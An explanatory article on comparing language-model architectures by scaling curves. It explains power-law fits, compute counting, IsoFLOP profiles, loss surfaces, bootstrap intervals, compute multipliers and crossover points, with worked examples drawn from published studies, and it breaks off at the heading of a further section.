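# Comparing neural network architectures by scaling curves

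## What does a scaling curve show that one training run cannot?

The architecture of a neural network specifies which operations each layer performs and how the output of one layer feeds the next. Researchers constantly propose new architectures for language models, which are networks that predict text. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted 2,919 papers on the subject in the three years to October 2026 in *ArchSpace*, which describes a public platform for testing such proposals. Researchers usually test a new design by training it and an established design on the same text, then comparing how well the two predict text that was not used in training.

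Most groups only have the resources to run this test on small models. They train two, find that the new one does better, and report an improvement. Anyone who wants to build a model with a thousand times the compute must then assume that the ranking still holds at that scale. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) objected that new research often appears "in a point-wise fashion with respect to scale". Four years later, Wang and colleagues still describe academic evaluations as "small-scale, single-point comparisons".

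Researchers can train each architecture at several sizes, fit a smooth function called a scaling curve to its results, and compare the curves rather than single runs.

### Loss, size and compute

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The model's loss, or cross-entropy loss, is the average over held-out text, and lower is better. A loss of 3.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 33 for the correct token, and a loss of 2.5 to about 1 in 12.

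The size of a training run depends on N, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), and D, the number of tokens of training text. Together they determine the training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the estimate of C that most later work uses. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

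For a model with 3.36 billion parameters trained on about 43 billion tokens, this rule gives 8.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Wang and colleagues trained a model of that size and calculated 9.8 × 10^20 FLOP, because they also counted operations whose number depends on context length.

The same amount of compute, C, can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. A curve of loss against compute normally assumes the best balance of model size and training text for each value of C, and researchers call this curve the compute-optimal frontier.

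### The architectures

The **LSTM** (long short-term memory network) was the standard language model before 2017. It processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size state. Learned gates control how much of the state to keep, overwrite and output. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the model cannot process the positions in a text in parallel during training.

The **transformer** has no such state. At each position, its attention layers combine information from all earlier positions, using weights that depend on the content. Training processes all positions in parallel, but the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the context length.

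A **linear recurrent model** again uses a fixed-size state, but simplifies the update by making it linear in that state. This allows parallel training, and computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The drawback is that the model must fit a long text into a state that does not grow.

A **hybrid model** mixes linear recurrent layers with full attention layers. Qwen3.5, one of Wang and colleagues' baselines, has three recurrent layers (of a type called Gated DeltaNet) for every attention layer.

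A **mixture of experts** changes a different part of the network. A layer has many blocks of parameters, called experts, instead of one block that processes every token. A small router sends each token to one or a few experts, so the model can have many parameters but use few of them on any one token.

Compute, not the number of parameters, usually goes on the horizontal axis because architectures differ in how much compute they use per parameter. In the experiments of Tay and colleagues, the "base" size of the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had nine times the parameters of the ordinary transformer but needed only about a tenth more compute per forward pass. The Universal Transformer applies the same parameters repeatedly, so it uses more compute per parameter. Plotting against parameter count instead of compute would therefore make the Universal Transformer look better and the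 Switch Transformer look worse.

Compute is also an imperfect measure, because it doesn't reflect how well an architecture suits the hardware. The large Universal Transformer needed fewer operations per forward pass than the large ordinary transformer (27.6 against 34.3, in the units of Tay and colleagues) but ran at less than half the speed on the same chips.

### The power law

The function that researchers most often fit to loss and compute is a power law with a constant added:

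L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

E is the irreducible loss, the level that the loss approaches as compute grows without limit. It is above zero because even an ideal model could not predict text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, equates E with the entropy of natural text. The rest of the loss, A·C^(−a), is reducible. The coefficient A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls.

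Subtracting E from both sides and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − a·log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. On logarithmic axes, then, the reducible loss plots as a straight line, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−a). Without the subtraction the line bends and flattens towards the right as L comes near E. Kaplan and colleagues did leave E out. They saw no flattening in their range and fitted the whole loss with an exponent of 0.050, so that ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%, though they noted that it had to level off somewhere above zero.

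The power law in compute, C, follows from another empirical law in parameters, N, and tokens, D. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* models the loss as E plus a term that falls as N^(−α) and a term that falls as D^(−β). With C ≈ 6ND fixed, the loss is lowest when a small proportional shift from tokens to parameters lowers the first term as much as it raises the second, which happens when α times the first term equals β times the second. The two terms therefore keep a fixed ratio along the compute-optimal frontier, and both fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Why the loss follows power laws is still unclear, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges.

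A single run gives one value of L at one value of C, which is one equation in the formula's three unknowns, E, A and a. A steep curve and a shallow curve can both pass through that point, so one run can't determine the slope. Estimating all three unknowns requires runs at three budgets or more, and testing the fit requires runs at additional budgets.

### Two curves, three verdicts

Suppose two hypothetical architectures have the same irreducible loss of 1.7. X follows L = 1.7 + 10·C^(−0.05), and Y follows L = 1.7 + 25.1·C^(−0.07). On a log-log plot of L − 1.7 against C, both curves are straight lines, and Y's starts higher but falls more steeply.

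| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss of X | Loss of Y | Verdict at this budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.96 | 3.08 | X is better |
| 10^20 | 2.70 | 2.70 | No difference |
| 10^22 | 2.49 | 2.42 | Y is better |

A group with 10^18 FLOP would be right to discard architecture Y, and a company with 10^22 FLOP would be right to want it. The two architectures' scaling curves cross at 10^20 FLOP, the crossover compute, and only someone who has both curves would know that they cross.

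Real results contain similar reversals, though less tidy ones. Tay and colleagues trained the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, at five sizes. At the smallest, its loss was 2.45, against 2.47 for the ordinary transformer. At the next size its loss was higher, 2.04 against 2.02, and at the largest size the gap had grown to 1.55 against 1.49, even though the Evolved Transformer used about 12% more compute per forward pass. The early lead may have been due to chance, but the gap at the largest size is harder to explain that way, because Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss of their own models varied by roughly 0.02 between runs that differed only in random seed.

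*Kunlun* (2026) compares two architectures for recommendation systems by their gain over a common baseline. At the smallest scale, both gained 0.31%. At thirty times that scale, one gained 0.79% and the other 0.50%. A test at the small scale alone would have shown no difference between them. The input features also changed between the scales, so the wider gap is not purely an effect of compute.

Sometimes the ranking of two architectures stays the same and only the size of the advantage changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one target loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so either figure alone would summarize the advantage poorly.

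Wang and colleagues fitted curves to the hybrid Qwen3.5 and to OLMo3, which uses only attention layers. The hybrid leads on the fitted frontiers by 0.050 at 10^18 FLOP and 0.026 at 10^20, and its predicted lead is 0.002 at 10^21, which is beyond the fitted data. A reader who saw only the first figure would expect a solid advantage and miss that the lead shrinks with compute, perhaps to almost nothing. When Wang and colleagues trained one larger model of each kind as a check, the hybrid did 0.008 better than its curve predicted and OLMo3 did 0.012 worse. Both errors are larger than the predicted 0.002 lead and both favour the hybrid, so the fitted curves probably exaggerate how fast its lead shrinks.

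Tuning is another source of error in a single comparison. Wang and colleagues trained the same one-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model eleven times on about 150 billion tokens, changing only the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and the batch size (the amount of text per adjustment). The final losses spanned a range of 0.024, nearly as much as the fitted gap between the two architectures at 10^20 FLOP. A new design can therefore look better or worse because of its settings alone. Fitting a curve does not correct bad tuning, but it makes it easier to detect than in a single run, because a badly tuned run tends to sit above the line through its neighbours.

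A basic scaling curve doesn't take much more compute than one large run. The procedure from Wang and colleagues that uses the least compute trains one model at each of five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The four smaller runs together add 44% to the compute used by the largest. Searching over model sizes and settings at every budget raises the total considerably.

### Origin of the practice

The first curves of this kind had data, not compute, on the horizontal axis. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how error falls as the training set grows in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained on subsets of each training set, each about double the size of the last, and at every size searched for the model that did best on a fixed validation set. For word-level language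 models, they compared LSTMs of two depths and a recurrent highway network on 0.1% to 40% of a corpus of about a billion words. The project used roughly 50 years of GPU time.

Hestness and colleagues divided a typical curve into three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing and the curve is flat. In the next region, error falls as a power law, and in the last the curve flattens again as error nears its irreducible level. The formula E + A·C^(−a) does not describe the first region, so a comparison made there does not show how architectures compare in the other two. When their larger language models began to drift off the power law, Hestness and colleagues took it as a sign of poor settings, and raising the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap.

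Hestness and colleagues found that a better architecture lowered the curve without making it steeper, though Gundlach and colleagues dispute this pattern for the step from LSTM to transformer. If all curves were parallel, architectures would rank the same at every scale, and researchers could pick a winner on small datasets and then enlarge it, without measuring a full curve. Hestness and colleagues recommended this, provided that the small test is already in the power-law region, but they left how to ensure that to future work. The shortcut is sound where slopes agree, but researchers need runs at several scales to find out whether they do.

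*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) predicted error from model size and data size jointly. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, then made loss against compute the standard plot for language models. They trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors), and plotted each model's loss during training against the compute spent so far. Small models have lower loss at first, but their loss levels off and larger models overtake them. The lower edge of all the curves together shows the best loss at each compute budget, and they fitted the power law to that edge.

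"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reports that a transformer's proportions have little effect on its loss when the number of parameters, N, is fixed. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is part of why we can speak of a single curve for the transformer, even though each point on it is a different network. However, the paper's comparison of the transformer with the LSTM still has the number of parameters on the horizontal axis.

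## How is a scaling curve fitted for one architecture?

Researchers first choose a grid of model sizes and token budgets. Next, they tune the learning rate at several sizes and fit a trend for how the best rate changes with size. They then train the models, record each one's final loss, and fit a function to the results. They keep the largest runs out of the fit and use them to test its predictions. Choices made in several of these steps can move the curve as much as a change of architecture does.

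### The grid of runs

In *Olmo Hybrid*, for example, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of seven sizes between 60 million and 1 billion parameters and measured each size at five token budgets. The budgets were 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times a base of 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio used for Chinchilla. This gave 35 measurements per architecture, each consisting of a model size N, a token count D and a loss.

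The spread of ratios is necessary because, if every model had 20 tokens per parameter, N and D would rise in proportion, and no fit could separate the effect of more parameters from that of more text. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, used a much wider spread to compare the transformer with xLSTM, a recent linear recurrent architecture. They trained some models at seven fixed ratios, from 22 to 2,200 tokens per parameter. For the rest, they fixed the compute and varied the model size. The 672 runs covered 80 million to 7 billion parameters and used 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total, a little over half the compute used to train Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021.

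### Learning rate and schedule

The best learning rate falls as models grow. A full search at every size would multiply the cost of the largest runs, so researchers search at the smaller sizes and extrapolate. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, describe this in detail. They compare optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter adjustments), but the same procedure works for architectures. At each size up to 664 million parameters they tried learning rates a factor of two apart, refined the search around the best ones, and kept the top five. They then fitted

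γ(P) = a·(b + P)^d

where γ is the learning rate and P is the number of parameters outside the embedding tables. The fit gave most weight to the best rates and the largest models. For their models of 1.41 and 2.62 billion parameters they took the rate from the formula without any search.

For AdamW, the usual optimizer, the exponent d was −0.52, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 30% of the learning rate. For their own optimizer, ADANA, d was −0.62. If both were tuned at a small size and then scaled by AdamW's trend, ADANA's learning rate would be about 1.6 times its best value after a hundredfold increase in size, and its curve would look flatter than it should. Architectures can differ in the same way, so Gundlach and colleagues fitted a separate trend of learning rate against size for each architecture.

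Not everyone does this. *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023) uses µTransfer, a set of scaling rules meant to keep the best learning rate about the same for small and large models. Beck and colleagues trained both their architectures with a recipe derived from xLSTM 7B's, and Merrill and colleagues kept optimizer settings identical across architectures. A shared recipe removes one difference between the runs, but it can favour the architecture it was tuned for.

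The learning rate also changes during a run. A common schedule lowers it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, and the final loss depends on whether that decline ends when training ends. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues tried schedules up to five times longer than the run, and the loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

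The loss halfway through a long training run is higher than the loss of a shorter run scheduled to end at that point, because the long run's learning rate is still high. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models, which made training on less text look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this one reason why the earlier work advised using most additional compute to add parameters and little to train on more text.

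With a cosine schedule, five token budgets require five runs. Merrill and colleagues avoided this by holding the learning rate steady, dropping it to zero over a short stretch at each budget, and then raising it again. One run to the largest budget yields all five measurements, using about half the compute of five separate runs.

Studies also measure loss differently. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss, which is a fair estimate of held-out loss as long as no text repeats. Merrill and colleagues averaged the loss over eleven held-out text collections. Either measure is fine within one study, but the two give different loss levels. Beck and colleagues warn against comparing losses even between their own runs at different context lengths, because a longer context changes which documents fit into a training sequence.

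### Three ways to fit the curve

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers and analysed them in three ways, and most later studies use at least one of these.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each with four learning-rate schedule lengths, and plotted every run's loss against the compute used so far. At each of 1,500 compute values, it selected the run with the lowest loss. These points form the lower envelope of the loss curves, much as in the earlier plots by Kaplan and colleagues, but with schedules of several lengths. All of the points fell in the last 15% of a run, which would be expected if a run is only competitive once its learning rate has come down.

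Gundlach and colleagues used an envelope to compare LSTMs and transformers. They took the frontier points from 10^16 FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the remaining loss. The method needs no assumption about how loss depends on N and D separately. But at the highest budgets the largest model has the lowest loss only because nobody trained a larger one, and when few model sizes are trained, the envelope sits somewhat above the true frontier.

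To build an **IsoFLOP profile**, a researcher fixes a compute budget, trains models of different sizes on as much text as the budget allows, and plots final loss against model size. The plot is U-shaped because models that are too small lack capacity, while models that are too large use up the budget before they have trained on enough text. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and fitted a parabola to each profile, with model size on a logarithmic axis. The bottom of each parabola gives the best model size and the lowest loss for that budget.

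The curve of loss against model size is quite flat near its minimum. According to the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted (given below), the best model at 10^20 FLOP has about 645 million parameters and a loss of 2.60. Halving or doubling that size raises the loss by only 0.02, which is about the variation between random seeds that Kaplan and colleagues estimated. Making the model four times too small or too large raises the loss by 0.08 to 0.09. The best size is therefore hard to locate precisely, but the lowest loss is easy to estimate, and a comparison of architectures depends mainly on the loss.

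*Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* applies the method to an ordinary next-token predictor and a diffusion model, which produces text by gradually removing noise. Each type of model has its own profiles, at compute budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP, and a power law fitted through the minima of those profiles gives its scaling curve. Separate profiles matter because the best balance of parameters and tokens can differ between architectures.

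**A loss surface.** The third method fits all the final losses at once with a function of both N and D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, even if the model is perfectly trained, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

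"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fits the five parameters of its loss surface by minimizing the Huber loss between the logarithms of predicted and observed losses. For a residual r, the Huber loss is r²/2 if |r| is below a threshold δ, and δ·(|r| − δ/2) above it. Small errors count quadratically and large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few failed runs don't dominate the fit. The paper sets δ to 0.001, which corresponds to an error of about 0.1% in the loss. Larger values of δ made the surface follow the small runs too closely and predict held-out large runs badly. Because the minimization can get stuck in a local minimum, the paper starts it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of initial values and keeps the best result.

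A surface uses every run, including those far from the best balance of parameters and tokens, but its accuracy depends on its formula. At a fixed budget, the formula's loss goes to infinity for very small and very large models, whereas a real model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of only about 10.8. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a surface that levels off at a maximum loss and also accounts for a limited supply of text. In that surface, the best reachable loss stays above E for any finite amount of text, and it gets worse beyond a certain model size even with unlimited compute. The two surfaces are similar near the best model size, so the choice between them matters mostly for badly unbalanced runs.

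A smaller change is an additional exponent γ, which Beck and colleagues include:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

With γ = 1, this is the original formula. Beck and colleagues estimate γ from the data and report a better fit, though this adds a sixth unknown.

### The compute-optimal frontier

A surface gives loss as a function of two variables, and a scaling curve needs loss as a function of compute. If C = 6ND, then D = C/(6N), and the loss at a fixed budget depends on N alone:

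L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6/C)^β·N^β

The second term falls as N grows and the third rises. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

αA·N^(−α) = βB·(6/C)^β·N^β

Solving for N gives the best model size, and dividing C/6 by it gives the best number of tokens:

N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Putting N* back into A/N^α gives a term proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the data term shrinks at the same rate. The whole frontier is therefore

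L*(C) = E + K·C^(−αβ/(α+β))

where the constant K depends on A, B, α and β.

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss to 70% of its previous value. The best model size grows as C^0.45 and the best token count as C^0.55. Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.46 and 0.54, and they give a best size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget. The formula gives 32 billion with the printed values of α and β. Rounding those values to two decimals can produce a gap that large over so many orders of magnitude.

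Including γ in the fit does not change the best N and D, because the values that minimize the bracketed expression also minimize that expression raised to the power γ. The frontier exponent does change, to γαβ/(α+β), so it would be a mistake to compare α and β from this fit with those from the original formula.

### Counting the compute

The derivation assumed C = 6ND, which counts only the arithmetic that uses the parameters. Attention also compares and mixes positions, which takes operations that involve no parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues count 4Td of these operations per token and layer in the forward pass, where T is the context length and d is the model's width. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, which take 24d² operations per token, so the additional attention operations increase the layer's compute by a fraction of about T/(6d).

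For a model of width 4,096, the attention operations that 6ND leaves out add 8% to the compute estimate at a context of 2,048 tokens, 33% at 8,192 and 67% at 16,384. Software that skips masked positions roughly halves these figures. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their full count of operations with 6ND for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found differences of at most 10%, too small to affect their analysis.

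The 6ND approximation fails when the compute of one of the architectures grows linearly with context length. If a transformer and a recurrent model have the same N and train on the same D, the rule assigns them the same compute, even though the transformer does more arithmetic, and the gap widens with context length. The transformer's points then sit too far to the left on the plot, and it looks more efficient than it is. Beck and colleagues, whose main runs used a context of 8,192 tokens, rejected the rule for this reason and counted operations separately for each architecture. The formula for N* no longer holds exactly with such a count, so one has to find the minimum numerically or read it from IsoFLOP profiles. Merrill and colleagues assume compute is proportional to N·D when they project how much compute a hybrid saves, so their projections leave out any saving from sequence layers that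 need less compute.

Another problem is whether to count embedding parameters when estimating compute. The smallest model of Ferbach and colleagues has 45.7 million parameters, but only 7.1 million of them are outside the embeddings, so the 6ND rule gives 6.5 times as much compute when embeddings are counted. For their largest model, with 2.62 billion parameters in total and 2.36 billion outside the embeddings, the difference is only 11%. From the smallest model to the largest, compute grows by 3.5 orders of magnitude with embeddings and 4.3 without them, so leaving them out makes the average slope about a fifth shallower for the same losses.

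There is no agreed convention for whether to count the embeddings and the output layer. Hoffmann and colleagues include the embeddings, *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* leaves out both the embeddings and the output layer, and Ferbach and colleagues count the output table but not the input one.

### Intervals and held-out runs

Researchers usually bootstrap a fit to see how well the data determine it. They refit the curve to many random samples of the runs and use the spread of the results to get an interval. Hoffmann and colleagues did this 100 times, each time on 80% of their data, and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles.

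| Method | Exponent of best model size in compute | Bootstrap range |
|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| IsoFLOP profiles | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Loss surface | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

The three estimates differ by more than we would expect from two of the ranges. The range for the surface is implausibly narrow for a fit with five unknowns, and it lies below the reported estimate of 0.46. Bootstrapping only measures how much the estimate depends on which runs are in the sample. It can't detect a wrong formula or a badly tuned learning rate, since every resample contains the same fault. It also gives intervals that are too narrow if it treats several measurements from one training run as independent.

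Merrill and colleagues ran 1,000 resamples and had the opposite problem. With all five unknowns free, the 95% intervals were too wide to draw a conclusion about any single coefficient. Different combinations of values can give nearly the same curve, such as a lower E with a smaller exponent and a higher E with a larger one. They therefore fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture and refitted E, A and B. The transformer's B was then 94.9, with an interval from 88.7 to 102.0, but this interval is useful only if it is right to use the same exponents for every architecture.

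Runs outside the fit provide a more direct test. Merrill and colleagues applied their transformer surface to two finished models from the Olmo 3 series. It predicted a loss of 2.16 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 2.05 for the one with 32 billion, and the actual losses were 2.17 and 2.02. The larger model used about 1,100 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, so an error of 1.7% is impressive. But the absolute error of 0.03 is larger than the gap of 0.026 that Wang and colleagues fitted between a hybrid and a transformer at 10^20 FLOP, so a curve that predicts one architecture's loss well can still be too imprecise to rank two architectures.

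Hoffmann and colleagues tested the balance between model size and training data that their fits recommended. The fits implied that Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget, so they spent the same compute on Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every evaluation. At 10^21 FLOP, they also trained a model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, and one with 4.74 billion, close to that of Kaplan and colleagues. The smaller model performed better. These experiments confirm the advice about balance but provide little evidence of how accurately the fit predicts loss.

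### Why exponents from different papers disagree

Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.050 for loss against compute, while the loss surface fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues implies 0.154. Most of this threefold difference can come from the formulas alone, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the whole loss, while the surface has a separate constant term, E. The exponents therefore don't by themselves show that the second set of transformers improves three times as fast.

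On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss at any point equals the exponent of the reducible loss times the share of the loss that is reducible. On Hoffmann and colleagues' frontier at 10^20 FLOP, the loss is 2.60, of which 0.91, or 35%, is reducible. The exponent is 0.154, so the slope there is 0.154 × 0.35, or about 0.054.

To see how much the exponent depends on E, one can take five points from that same frontier, one at each power of ten from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, subtract an assumed irreducible loss E, and fit a straight line to the logarithms.

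| Irreducible loss subtracted | Fitted exponent | Predicted loss at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 1.62 |
| 1.50 | 0.126 | 1.85 |
| 1.69 (the true value here) | 0.154 | 1.91 |
| 1.90 | 0.208 | 2.00 |

The fitted exponent varies almost fourfold with the assumed value of E, although the five points stay the same. The fits with a wrong E all pass within 0.1 of every point, and the misfit would be hard to notice with noisy losses over a shorter range. Extrapolation makes the error clear, because the line fitted without E predicts a loss of 1.62 at 10^24 FLOP, below the lowest possible loss of 1.69.

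Recent papers still use different forms. The transformer surface of Merrill and colleagues has α = 0.252 and β = 0.213, which implies a frontier exponent of 0.115. Ferbach and colleagues compare optimizers with a sum of two power laws in compute plus a floor shared by all the optimizers, so their fit has no single exponent. Beck and colleagues fit both a surface with E and γ and, for runs at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a plain power law without E. The exponents from the plain power law can be compared with each other, but not with the 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues.

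The fitted exponent also depends on the range of compute. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last third of their frontier points, they got three different lines because the frontier bends slightly. Two research groups using the same formula could therefore report different exponents for the same architecture if one trained small models and the other trained large ones.

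An exponent of 0.05 for one architecture in one paper and 0.15 for another in a second paper is therefore not evidence that the second architecture scales better. To compare them, one needs the original losses and must refit both sets with the same formula and the same way of counting compute. Beck and colleagues released the data from their runs, so this can be done for xLSTM and the transformer.

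## How do two fitted curves yield a compute multiplier and a crossover?

When two fitted curves are plotted together, the vertical distance between them is the difference in loss at a given compute budget. The horizontal distance shows how many times as much compute one architecture needs as the other to reach the same loss, and this ratio is the compute multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means that one architecture reaches the same loss with half the compute. A loss gap of 0.03 is harder to interpret without knowing how much compute it takes to lower the loss by that amount.

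*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) defines the multiplier at a given loss as the compute the standard architecture needs to reach that loss, divided by the compute the new one needs. A multiplier above 1 means the new architecture needs less compute. Gundlach and colleagues call the same ratio the compute-equivalent gain, and distinguish the function, which has a value at every budget, from its value at a single budget.

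### The algebra

Let P be the standard architecture and Q the new one, and suppose that they share the irreducible loss E:

L_P(C) = E + A_P·C^(−a_P)

L_Q(C) = E + A_Q·C^(−a_Q)

Solving each equation for compute gives the budget at which each architecture reaches a loss ℓ:

C_P = (A_P/(ℓ − E))^(1/a_P)

C_Q = (A_Q/(ℓ − E))^(1/a_Q)

If both exponents equal a, then ℓ − E cancels when we divide the first budget by the second, and the multiplier is the same at every loss:

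multiplier = (A_P/A_Q)^(1/a)

Because a is small, 1/a is large, so a slight difference in coefficient becomes a large difference in compute. With a = 0.05, the multiplier is the ratio of coefficients raised to the 20th power. If P's coefficient is 1% higher than Q's, the multiplier is 1.22, and if it is 5% higher, the multiplier is 2.65. With the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, the same differences give multipliers of 1.07 and 1.37.

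Converting a loss difference into a compute multiplier magnifies noise in the same way. On Hoffmann and colleagues' frontier at 10^20 FLOP, a loss difference of 0.02, which is about the variation between random seeds, changes the apparent multiplier by about 15%.

With unequal exponents, the multiplier depends on the budget. If P has compute C, its reducible loss is A_P·C^(−a_P), and putting that into the formula for C_Q gives

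multiplier(C) = (A_P/A_Q)^(1/a_Q) · C^(1 − a_P/a_Q)

The multiplier is itself a power of compute, so it plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line is flat if the architectures differ only in coefficient and rises if Q has the larger exponent. Chen and colleagues use this distinction to classify changes to the transformer. One of their variants, which gains layers partway through training, had a multiplier of 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 at 10^20. A line through those values has a slope of 0.038, which corresponds to an exponent only about 4% larger than the standard transformer's.

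Within the measured range, interpolation gives a multiplier without the fitted formula. For each standard run, Chen and colleagues interpolate between the two nearest runs of the variant to find the compute at which the variant reaches the same loss. Their multipliers at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP therefore depend very little on E. They project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP by extrapolating curves fitted on a second dataset, and this figure does depend on E.

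The curves cross where the multiplier equals 1. Setting the two reducible losses equal and solving for compute gives

C* = (A_Q/A_P)^(1/(a_Q − a_P))

If the exponents are equal, the formula has no solution, because parallel lines do not meet.

### A worked example

Measure compute in units of 10^18 FLOP and write it c. Let P have a reducible loss of 1.00·c^(−0.05) and Q one of 1.05·c^(−0.06). Q starts 5% higher but falls faster. Its multiplier over P is

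(1/1.05)^(1/0.06) · c^(1 − 0.05/0.06) ≈ 0.443·c^(1/6)

| c (10^18 FLOP) | Reducible loss of P | Reducible loss of Q | Multiplier of Q over P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.915 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 1.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 2.06 |

The curves cross at c* = 1.05^(1/0.01) = 1.05^100 ≈ 131, or about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. At c = 1, architecture Q needs more than twice as much compute as P, and at c = 10,000 it needs about half as much.

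The multipliers in the table refer to P's budget. If we instead start from Q's budget and calculate how much compute P would need to match Q, the multiplier is 0.38 at c = 1 and 2.4 at c = 10,000. The two versions agree only at the crossover or when the exponents are equal, so a multiplier that changes with scale is ambiguous unless we know whose budget it refers to.

The coefficients and their ratio also depend on the unit of compute. Q's coefficient is 1.05 times P's when c is in units of 10^18 FLOP, but 1.59 times P's (12.6 versus 7.9) when c is in plain FLOP. A coefficient is the reducible loss at one unit of compute, so in plain FLOP it is an extrapolation to 1 FLOP, where no model exists. A statement such as "Q has a 5% worse coefficient" therefore depends on the unit, although the compute at which the curves cross does not.

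### Why close slopes make a poor crossover

If Q's true exponent is 0.058 instead of 0.060, the crossover moves from 131 to about 445, and if it is 0.062, the crossover moves to about 58. These shifts are large because the formula divides by the difference between the two exponents. An error of 0.002 is only 3% of Q's exponent but 20% of that difference. The crossover would be at about 17,000 if Q's exponent were 0.055 and about 4 × 10^10 if it were 0.052. At 0.050, the two exponents would be equal and there would be no crossover.

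Nearly parallel lines also stay close together over a long range. P and Q are within 0.02 of each other from c = 14 to c = 2,700, almost a factor of 200. In that range, either could come out ahead in a single pair of runs. To show that Q is ahead, a researcher would need either about 20 times the compute at which the curves cross, where Q's lead reaches 0.02, or many runs with different seeds.

These figures assume that Q's coefficient, its loss at c = 1, stays fixed while the exponent changes. That assumption matters a great deal:

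| Budget at which Q's loss stays fixed | Crossover if the exponent is 0.062 | Crossover if the exponent is 0.058 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^16 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^18 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 10^19 FLOP | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP |

In the first row, we write the curve in plain FLOP and change only the exponent. The crossover can then move across more than eight orders of magnitude, but Q's loss at 10^18 FLOP also changes by 8 or 9%, which the training runs would rule out. The last row pivots the line around the middle of a dataset that spans 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. This variation is closer to what the data allow.

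Gundlach and colleagues ran into the same problem when they widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%. Their extrapolated estimate of total efficiency gains by 2023 ranged from 485x to 35,860x with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, and from 17x to 2.16 million x with the coefficient held fixed.

### Resampling the runs

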